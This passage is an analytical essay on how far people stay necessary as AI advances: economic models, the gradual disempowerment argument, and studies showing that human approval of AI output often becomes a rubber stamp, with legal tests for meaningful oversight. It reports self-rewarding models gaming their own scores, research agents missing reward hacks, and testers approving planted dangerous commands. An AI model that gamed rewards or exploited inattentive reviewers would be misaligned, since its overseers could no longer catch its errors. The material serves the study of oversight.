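Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, attributes the human remainder to novelty. A task consists of $E$ decisions, and for a share $\nu$ of them the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, and also check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work. If each of these jobs costs a fixed amount per decision, the human effort is

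$$H = (\nu + c_{\text{check}} + c_{\text{correct}} + c_{\text{divide}})\,E$$

A task twice as big therefore takes twice the human effort. Better AI lowers the four numbers in the brackets, but effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all of them reach zero. Effort then drops to a fixed amount, such as the time it takes to make the request.

Liang admits that the proportionality is built into the assumptions. It also offers limited reassurance, because effort can stay proportional and still become tiny. In a simulated task of 5,000 decisions, the person spends 1.05 units of effort per decision if the AI can infer nothing about what they want, but only 0.06 if it can infer 99 percent. In an illustrative version with many workers, the best team size for a task this large falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with AI that multiplies each person's output by ten.

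The model also assumes the AI doesn't learn during a task. If the AI learned from each answer, so that the chance of needing help on the $t$-th decision was $1/t$, the person would have to specify about 9 of the 5,000 decisions. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail, though no system had shown such learning when the paper appeared in March.

Checking is another weak point. When a program such as Lean checks a proof, people have to vet only the statement of the theorem, so the human effort doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Liang allows for such exceptions in mathematics and some engineering. The model fits product design or public policy better, since no program can recognise a good answer in those fields.

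### When one bad task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of the result depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task badly ruins the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Workers in the model divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, they have more time for the others.

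For example, a lawyer spends two hours on each of four tasks and does each at a quality of 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The quality of the whole is the product of the four, $0.7^4$, or 0.24. Software then takes over two of the tasks and also does them at 0.7. The lawyer now has four hours for each of the other two and reaches 0.9 on them, so the whole improves to $0.7^2 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.40, even though the software is no better than the lawyer was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it helps explain why workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job.

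If the software improves from 0.7 to 0.99, any further improvement in the lawyer's two tasks is worth twice as much as before, including an improvement that comes from replacing the lawyer with a better machine. Gans therefore warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. The benefit to workers depends on there being an essential task that a person with enough time does better than a machine.

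People may also lose their part in the work suddenly. Automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so a firm may change little for years and then buy a whole package of tools, even if AI has been improving smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and finds that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever has the comparative advantage can fail when AI performs several steps in a row. A person who is good at the fifth of ten steps may lose that step to AI because the firm would rather not stop the AI halfway, explain the work to the person and then hand it back.

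### An economy that would not miss us

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any useful work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy, food, logistics and science are his likely examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and judging court cases, because growth can continue without more of it. All bottleneck work is eventually automated in the model, since a fixed number of people doing any of it would hold back everything else. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

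$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the supply of computing power, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $C_s$ is the computing power it would take to do one such person's work, and $A$ converts computing power into output. In the O-ring model, people's work multiplies the value of the machines' work, but in this model it is only added on, so if the people left, the machines would produce as much as before.

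Nobody in this economy can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. As $Q$ grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates of $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain. Eight billion people would therefore supply at least $8 \times 10^{24}$, thousands of times the $10^{21}$ he gives for all the world's computers, based on 2023 estimates. But he also cites a long-run limit of $10^{54}$, at which people would account for less than one part in $10^{26}$ of total computing power.

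In this model, workers as a group still don't end up poorer than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone would have to compete with the machines for them.

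He concludes that "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," which applies the removal test to everyone at once. An economy could still have full employment with nobody in its locus of intelligence, because some supplementary work would be worth too little to justify using computing power on it, and people could keep doing that work.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published reply, that computing power can't replace an athlete, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They are probably right, but this protects the athlete's job more than it protects human thinking. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing so fast, noting that the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent by 2015–2018. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which found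 that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That period would be considerably shorter if the cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

Other economists also expect delay. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that weak links, tasks that hold back the rest of production, limit the growth from automation. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth accelerates only after the vast majority of the weak links are automated. But a bottleneck need not be a person. Even if AI did all the research, it would still be difficult to get many agents to work usefully on one project at once, according to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

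The models conflict less than their titles suggest. In all of them, people matter as long as some essential part of the work needs them. The models differ on whether such a part will always exist, but each assumes its answer, so none provides evidence that it will.

### Keeping people in by design

If nothing guarantees that AI will need people, developers could try to build AI that works best with people. This is the idea behind Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, which they consider faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone.

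They argue that collaboration would speed up progress because people and AI currently excel at different things, and because AI needs new ideas as well as faster coding. They point out that earlier breakthroughs, such as pairing the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet network, took human researchers many failed attempts. They also think developers have neglected to train models to collaborate on research, and that this ability might improve with training, as coding did. The paper sets out a position and contains no experiments.

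Later work gives the claim about speed some support. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing research agents to create new AI tests, and found that the people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that models can train themselves well where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but that the method works less well elsewhere. Models that reward themselves also learn to produce answers that they wrongly score highly. This suggests that people will speed up research most where no automatic check exists.

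But this evidence is all about current systems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the opposite argument about speed: research gets harder as it advances, so a process that relies on people needs ever more human effort to keep going. The paper also considers it unclear how well existing self-improving systems make frontier AI research more efficient. In the 100-hour example, a laboratory without people would move faster than one with them if each of its research cycles produced more than about a third as much progress as the other laboratory's. The 15 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in October's test of AI research would be too little, though that test measured something slightly different.

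The safety claim is more plausible in principle, since a person involved at every step has more chances to notice that the research is heading in a harmful direction. Anthropic's models already do much of its coding, yet its *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. The agents evidently need watching, since *Aligning Autoresearch* found that they could not adequately locate reward hacks, places where work earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. People would help only if they could find these hacks themselves, which is hard for them too in a large codebase. The paper's own method for training agents to work with people has them practise with simulated people instead of real ones.

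Once people slow the research down but still make it safer, safety is the only one of Weston and Foerster's two reasons for involving them that still holds, and it is hard to act on alone. A laboratory that keeps people involved bears the full disadvantage of being slower, while everyone shares the benefit of safer AI. It has to trust that its rivals will do the same, or persuade a government to make them. Weston and Foerster urge the AI community to embrace their vision, but that won't restrain a laboratory that prefers to be first. They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement would therefore give people a say in how such a system develops, but wouldn't make them necessary to it afterwards.

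### Deciding what to want

People might leave the research to AI and still decide what it is for. Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

There is a good case that setting goals is different from other roles, such as diagnosis, that a better AI can take over. If a patient prefers two active years to five in hospital, a doctor's greater knowledge of medicine does not make the doctor's preference the right one. An AI that chose the five years would have failed, however well it carried out the treatment, because what the patient wants is part of what counts as success.

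That makes people necessary without making them part of the locus of intelligence. A six-year-old who asks for a treehouse sets the goal, but the parent who builds it does the thinking. The child's wish determines what gets built, not how well it is designed. A person who sets a goal contributes intelligence only if setting it takes judgement. But judgement is a skill, and AI may become better at it than people, as it has with other skills. The more the role depends on a person's judgement rather than just their wants, the more they contribute intellectually, but the less secure the role is.

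The best reply is that people often discover what they want only when they see the options. Liang gives the example of telling an AI to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction is short and the result is easy to check. But it leaves open whether the owner would accept an app that is legally dubious or that collapses after six months, and the owner may never have considered this. The AI can't look up a preference that its owner hasn't formed yet. It can predict the owner's reaction, perhaps well, but the only direct check on the prediction is the reaction. So a person who keeps reacting to proposals does more than the child who asked for a treehouse.

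People need to understand an AI's proposals to respond to them well. The AI also influences their decision by choosing which proposals they see. Suppose a health minister asks an AI for ways to reduce deaths from heart disease, and it narrows 1,000 programmes to three. If all 1,000 were equally likely to be chosen at first, selecting one takes about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000$). The minister's choice among the three supplies about 1.6 of these bits, or 16 percent, and the AI's shortlist supplies the rest. The minister feels in charge and has made a real choice, but only among programmes the AI had already selected.

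A minister who knows more can supply more of the information. Suppose they refuse anything that takes money from rural hospitals, which rules out 900 of the programmes in advance, and then choose from a shortlist of three. They have then supplied about half of the information. But to do this they have to know that rural hospitals are at risk. If the AI is the first to think of a method that threatens something nobody has ever had to protect, the minister won't know to forbid it.

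A minister doesn't need to be able to design a health programme to choose one sensibly, and an AI could explain the options. Jurors reach reasonable verdicts on evidence they could not have gathered. But jurors hear from two sides, each with a motive to expose what the other leaves out, while the minister hears from the system that drew up the options. Large goals also contain many smaller ones. Someone has to decide how much a programme may cost, whose deaths count as preventable and when to give up. In long conversations about data analysis, chatbots already introduce more of the requirements than their users do.

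Setting the goals is enough to make people matter, but it keeps them part of the locus of intelligence only if they understand the options well enough to choose better than chance and better than an AI would choose for them. Someone must also carry out their choices.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Governments and companies might stop doing what people want even if every AI system obeys its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument has four main premises:

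1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI can remove that dependence by doing the work instead.
3. Competition rewards the firms and states that let it.
4. A loss of human influence in one area makes it harder to protect in the others.

It follows that people's influence over their own institutions will decline, and perhaps never recover.

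On the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people use deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, from the influence they have simply because they are needed. Wages make up about 60 percent of the US economy and consumer spending about 70 percent, so businesses depend on the same people as workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. The evidence that this dependence matters comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still depends on its people's work. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a large income from elsewhere, but doesn't show that they could survive if the state no longer needed its citizens.

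The second premise is a weaker version of Restrepo's. It requires AI to do enough that a strike, a tax revolt or a refusal to serve no longer hurts, but not to be able to do everything. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which did arithmetic but still needed someone who knew when arithmetic would help.

The third premise follows only partly from the arithmetic of bottlenecks. Removing people saves a firm money when the delays they cause cost more than the mistakes they prevent would. An airline that removed a useful check and lost aircraft as a result would not gain an advantage for long. The premise is most convincing where the firm doesn't pay for its mistakes, or where they take years to appear. Kulveit and colleagues add that the expectation of automation may be enough to start the process. If young people think AI will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, and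 employers will then have more reason to automate.

For the fourth, they note that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Trying to fix the problem can also shift it elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, but the state no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment requires further assumptions, since a very small share of an enormous economy could still feed everyone. But even relative disempowerment would mean that people had not remained in charge by setting the goals.

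### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that governments could legally require human oversight of important decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that doesn't. AI may also write and interpret so much of the law that citizens can no longer follow it. Countries do keep some costly rules, so these problems don't prove that laws will fail, but they are a reason to seek international agreements.

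A more substantial objection is that people can remain rich and powerful by owning computing power if most income goes to its owners, as in Restrepo's model. He suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Timing is part of the difficulty, because people who own little now would have to buy their share out of wages while they still earn enough to save. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses, and workers' saving with it, if the loss of tasks that need people outweighs the gains from augmentation and a more productive economy. People who already own a lot can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning a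 company also gives little control to someone who can't follow what it does.

Voting doesn't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they turn out to vote. This is probably the best evidence against the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. They also fear that governments could lose less by rolling back civil liberties once they no longer needed citizens' work, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. The evidence from pensioners is also limited, because they live among working people who expect to retire. Nobody has yet seen how long votes keep their influence in a country that needs hardly anyone's work.

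Thompson and colleagues' evidence on the cost of automation suggests that adoption may be slow. That would give people more time to respond, but it is not an objection to an argument about gradual change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a better objection. It critiques the mechanisms in two scenarios of gradual change, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That combination may be unstable, because chip factories and power grids need orderly societies, and a government facing mass unemployment might well restrict the technology responsible. But it would have to act early, while workers could still cause disruption by striking.

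Aligned AI advisers might help most. If everyone had a capable AI that faithfully represented their interests, it could read the legislation, explain the minister's 1,000 programmes and warn when an institution was drifting. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. An honest adviser to a company might correctly recommend replacing its human reviewers because its competitors had done so, and every other company's adviser could honestly give the same advice.

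This reply underrates what advisers could do for groups. The companies in the example all lose something they value because none can trust the others to hold back. Good advisers could help them negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept to it. But an adviser can only bargain with what its client has to offer, so an agreement that protects people's influence will be easier to get while firms and states still need people's work.

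## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

Rules for keeping people in charge of AI often require a person to approve what a machine proposes. That person is a rubber stamp if their approval does not depend on whether the proposal is right, and they can be one even with full legal power to refuse. From outside, an office staffed by rubber stamps may look exactly like one with working oversight.

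### Two reviewers who approve 94 percent

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 60. One reviewer picks the 60 at random and can expect to catch about one error, while the other catches 18. A manager who looks only at approval rates can't tell them apart, because both approve 94 percent of the outputs.

The difference shows up in how much more often a reviewer rejects wrong outputs than right ones:

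$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. A rubber stamp is a reviewer for whom it is zero.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 60 at random | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Catches 18 errors | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
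| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If the AI made one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and the practical way to do this is to plant known errors among the ordinary outputs. If a reviewer catches half of all errors, a test with 20 planted errors can easily put the rate anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, while 100 planted errors narrow the range to about 40 to 60. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a reviewer who notices a misspelt drug name may still miss a wrong dose. They should also be about as rare as real errors, because people look harder when they expect to find something. If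 2 percent of outputs contain errors, a test with 100 planted errors needs 5,000 outputs.

### Three systems with a person at the end

Reviewers can catch errors only if they have enough time, the information that would reveal an error, the skill to recognise it and the authority to act on it. Even then, they may stop looking if errors are rare, or if their employer blames them for delays but never for errors they miss.

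The American health insurer Cigna seems to have left its doctors without the time or information to review claims. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a Cigna algorithm compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, so more time alone would not have helped them much.

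Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how fast they cleared these cases. Requests to approve expensive treatment in advance went through a slower process, for which dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes. In an article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, a former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job that quickly.

Cigna called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. It declined to answer further questions.

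The investigation did not establish how many of the denials were wrong. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported on a congressional letter that cited an overturn rate of about 80 percent, but that rate was for refusals of advance approval, which are a different kind of decision. The error rate matters little for judging the doctors' part, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file will sign a wrong denial as readily as a right one. If the former employees are correct, the doctors' signatures were a rubber stamp, however accurate the algorithm was.

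One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal such a denial.

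In Poland, the problem had more to do with authority and the lack of any clear standard of error. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that scored unemployed people on 24 questions and sorted them into three profiles. People in the third profile could apply for very little help. The government meant the program to advise clerks, who were responsible for the final decision. But many clerks left the decision to the computer, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles by one count, and *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* puts the share they questioned at under 1 percent.

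In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of staff said the system was useless for their everyday work, so few of these clerks can have been in awe of it. But they had to give a written reason only when they departed from its recommendation. They may also have found it hard to say what made a profile wrong, because the ministry had adjusted the scoring to sort fixed shares of the unemployed into each profile, and the law specified only that help should suit a person's needs.

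The small number of changes probably understates how much judgement the clerks used. Some chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they or the unemployed person wanted, then approved the result. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influenced how well staff supervised it. Most earlier research had looked only at people's cognitive limits.

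Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default for permission before running commands. It shows users the relevant command and gives them full authority to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate says little about whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test that, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

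Anthropic does not give the testers' rejection rate for harmless commands. If it was about 3 percent, as among ordinary users, their sensitivity was about 11 points overall and 2 points late in a session, which is very close to a rubber stamp. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own computers. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

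People can say no to Claude Code when the question seems worth their attention. Users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Approving a plan is a single decision about what the user wants, while permission requests can come by the hundred and nearly all deserve a yes. Many users have stopped answering these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

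### Automation bias and its lookalikes

People often explain cases like these by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it. But reviewers can let errors through for other reasons, and a test with planted errors would not by itself show why a reviewer missed them.

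| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer gets a case right alone but wrong after seeing the machine's answer |
| Fatigue | Sensitivity falls during a session and recovers after a rest |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer misses errors they used to catch, even without the machine's answer |
| Reasonable trust | The reviewer skips checks when an error is unlikely or cheap, and makes them otherwise |

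Claude Code's testers show the falling sensitivity one would expect from fatigue. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention. The Polish clerks may have had none of these problems, since someone who thinks a recommendation is useless but follows it to avoid paperwork is responding to incentives.

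Automation bias and fatigue are also hard to separate in practice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

A reviewer who approves AI output without checking it may have good reason to trust it, though this is easy to mistake for a failing. If a check takes two minutes and one output in 500 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer spends about 17 hours for each error found. Skipping the check makes sense if a typical error takes an hour to fix, but not if it could kill somebody. Even where skipping it is reasonable, the firm may be wrong to tell customers that a person has checked the work.

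### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think carefully about what they have. It also describes a study in which doctors accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

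*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
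|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product's errors might be easier or harder to spot.

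Language models add fluent explanations to their advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, gave some physicians advice with deliberate errors and others advice without them. All were trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, and the other group scored about 14 points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Accuracy in naming the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower in the group given errors. Both groups had AI, so the 14-point difference is the effect of the errors, not of using AI, as the newsletter claims.

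*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) examines what persuades physicians to change their minds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the answer of an AI system built on Llama-4 Scout and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

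The paper's figures also give a rough estimate of sensitivity, based on the cases where either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. A physician who did not adopt the AI's answer in these cases counts as rejecting it.

| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) | 12 points |
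| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 26 points |
| All cases | 31 of 48 (65%) | 61 of 171 (36%) | 29 points |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise that physicians' resistance to wrong AI advice fell from 92 to 35 percent when a source seemed to support it. The fall is alarming, but the higher figure partly reflects general distrust, because the same physicians also rejected two thirds of the right advice when no source seemed to support it. When a source did seem to support the AI, they accepted most of its advice, right or wrong.

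The physicians had reason to trust the AI more when they found a supporting source. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93 percent of the time when at least two of them found one, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. The sources were good evidence on average, but they were misleading when the AI was wrong and the physicians most needed to resist its advice. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 cases of wrong advice. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to agree with the AI may have judged its citations more generously.

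Two studies of pathologists found effects that look much smaller. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the harm occurred in about one in ten of the cases where it could have. The 0.2 percent describes how often patients might suffer with this particular AI, while the one-in-ten rate is a better measure of how reviewers respond to its errors.

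In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match it 67 times. Of these changes, 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse, so on this question the changes did more harm than good. Harmful changes occurred in about 7 percent of all assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

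In all of these studies, people had a case in front of them and were supposed to think about it. A reviewer who has hundreds of cases and is scored on speed will probably do worse.

### How skipping checks can spread

A person's decision to skip a check also affects people who rely on their work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone would be better off if nobody did.

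Suppose two analysts use AI to write reports and build on each other's results. Checking a report takes its writer 3 units of effort and saves each analyst 2 units by preventing errors. If both check, each saves 4 and spends 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one checks, the checker loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither checks, both get 0. Each analyst is better off not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1.

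In the model, people move between five ways of using AI, which range from working through the reasons before adopting a conclusion to accepting it by default. Which one they use depends on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiring it is to check. Someone who mainly wants to produce a lot may check less, notice fewer errors as a result, and see no reason to check more.

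The model's formula for the benefit of accepting AI output by default is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn$$

where $n$ is the number of people who do so, $P(n)$ is the quality of the results, $C$ is the effort they take, and $r$ is the benefit, per person, of working the same way as others. When $n$ passes a certain point, quality falls because unchecked errors pile up and people lose the ability to judge the work.

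For example, suppose unchecked results start at a quality of 0.9 and take 1 unit of effort, while checked results have a quality of 0.95 and take 2. Ignoring the benefit of conformity, skipping the checks yields a quality of 0.9 per unit of effort, and checking yields 0.475. If everyone skips the checks and the quality of unchecked results drops to 0.6, skipping still yields more and conformity adds to its advantage, so the group is locked in because no individual gains by going back to checking.

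Lock-in is one of three stable outcomes in the paper. In the other two, a persistent minority who care about accuracy or understanding may keep checking, or institutions may impose audits and rules about sources that change which behavior is rewarded. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show which outcome is most likely. Dividing quality by effort is also a strong assumption, since it scores a mediocre report written in half the time nearly twice as high as an excellent one. That may suit routine memos but not surgery. People who suffer the consequences of their own errors also have a reason to check even when their colleagues don't. If the model is roughly right, rubber stamps should be most common where the mistakes harm someone else, as they did Cigna's patients.

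### What the law counts as involvement

Supervision by frontline staff is the most common safeguard for algorithms in the public sector, according to a seminar announcement from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. European law has several tests for whether this supervision is real.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidelines meant to stop organisations from avoiding this rule by having someone sign each decision. Under the guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

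The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rule can therefore apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the distinction in statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. But the act also relaxed the rules, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically as long as they inform people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

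Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

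These rules mostly describe conditions under which a person could catch an error. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors would have failed the requirement on relevant data. Maryland's insurance regulator reached a similar view under state law, saying that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. But the testers who approved dangerous commands were paid professionals who could read each command and had the authority to reject it. They would pass much of the European test, although 86 percent of them missed the planted error. To find out whether human involvement was meaningful, a regulator could ask for the reviewers' sensitivity.

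Courts have also stopped systems without deciding whether the human role was real. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling of the unemployed in 2018 because a minister's regulation, rather than a statute, specified which personal data the program could use. The government dropped the program the next year.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final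 decision. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong, while those who chose the system escape blame.

The Polish program fits this argument. The ministry could call it advisory because clerks made the final decision, but even a diligent clerk could not change the scoring or the limited help available to people in the third profile.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

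People do sometimes catch errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected nearly all the wrong advice that seemed to lack support, and the outside doctor who read van Terheyden's records reversed two earlier decisions. These examples are consistent with Green's proposal, since he asks for evidence about each arrangement and does not assume that every reviewer will fail. They do count against reading his survey as proof that oversight is hopeless.

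A more practical objection is that agencies may keep using flawed algorithms even if the law stops requiring a person to approve decisions. People harmed by a decision would then lose access to someone who could reverse it. This is a good argument for keeping appeals, but a weaker one for requiring a person to sign off on every decision. Appeals help only the people who make them, but the reviewer sees fewer cases than someone giving routine approval, has a specific complaint to examine, and may work for a different organization.

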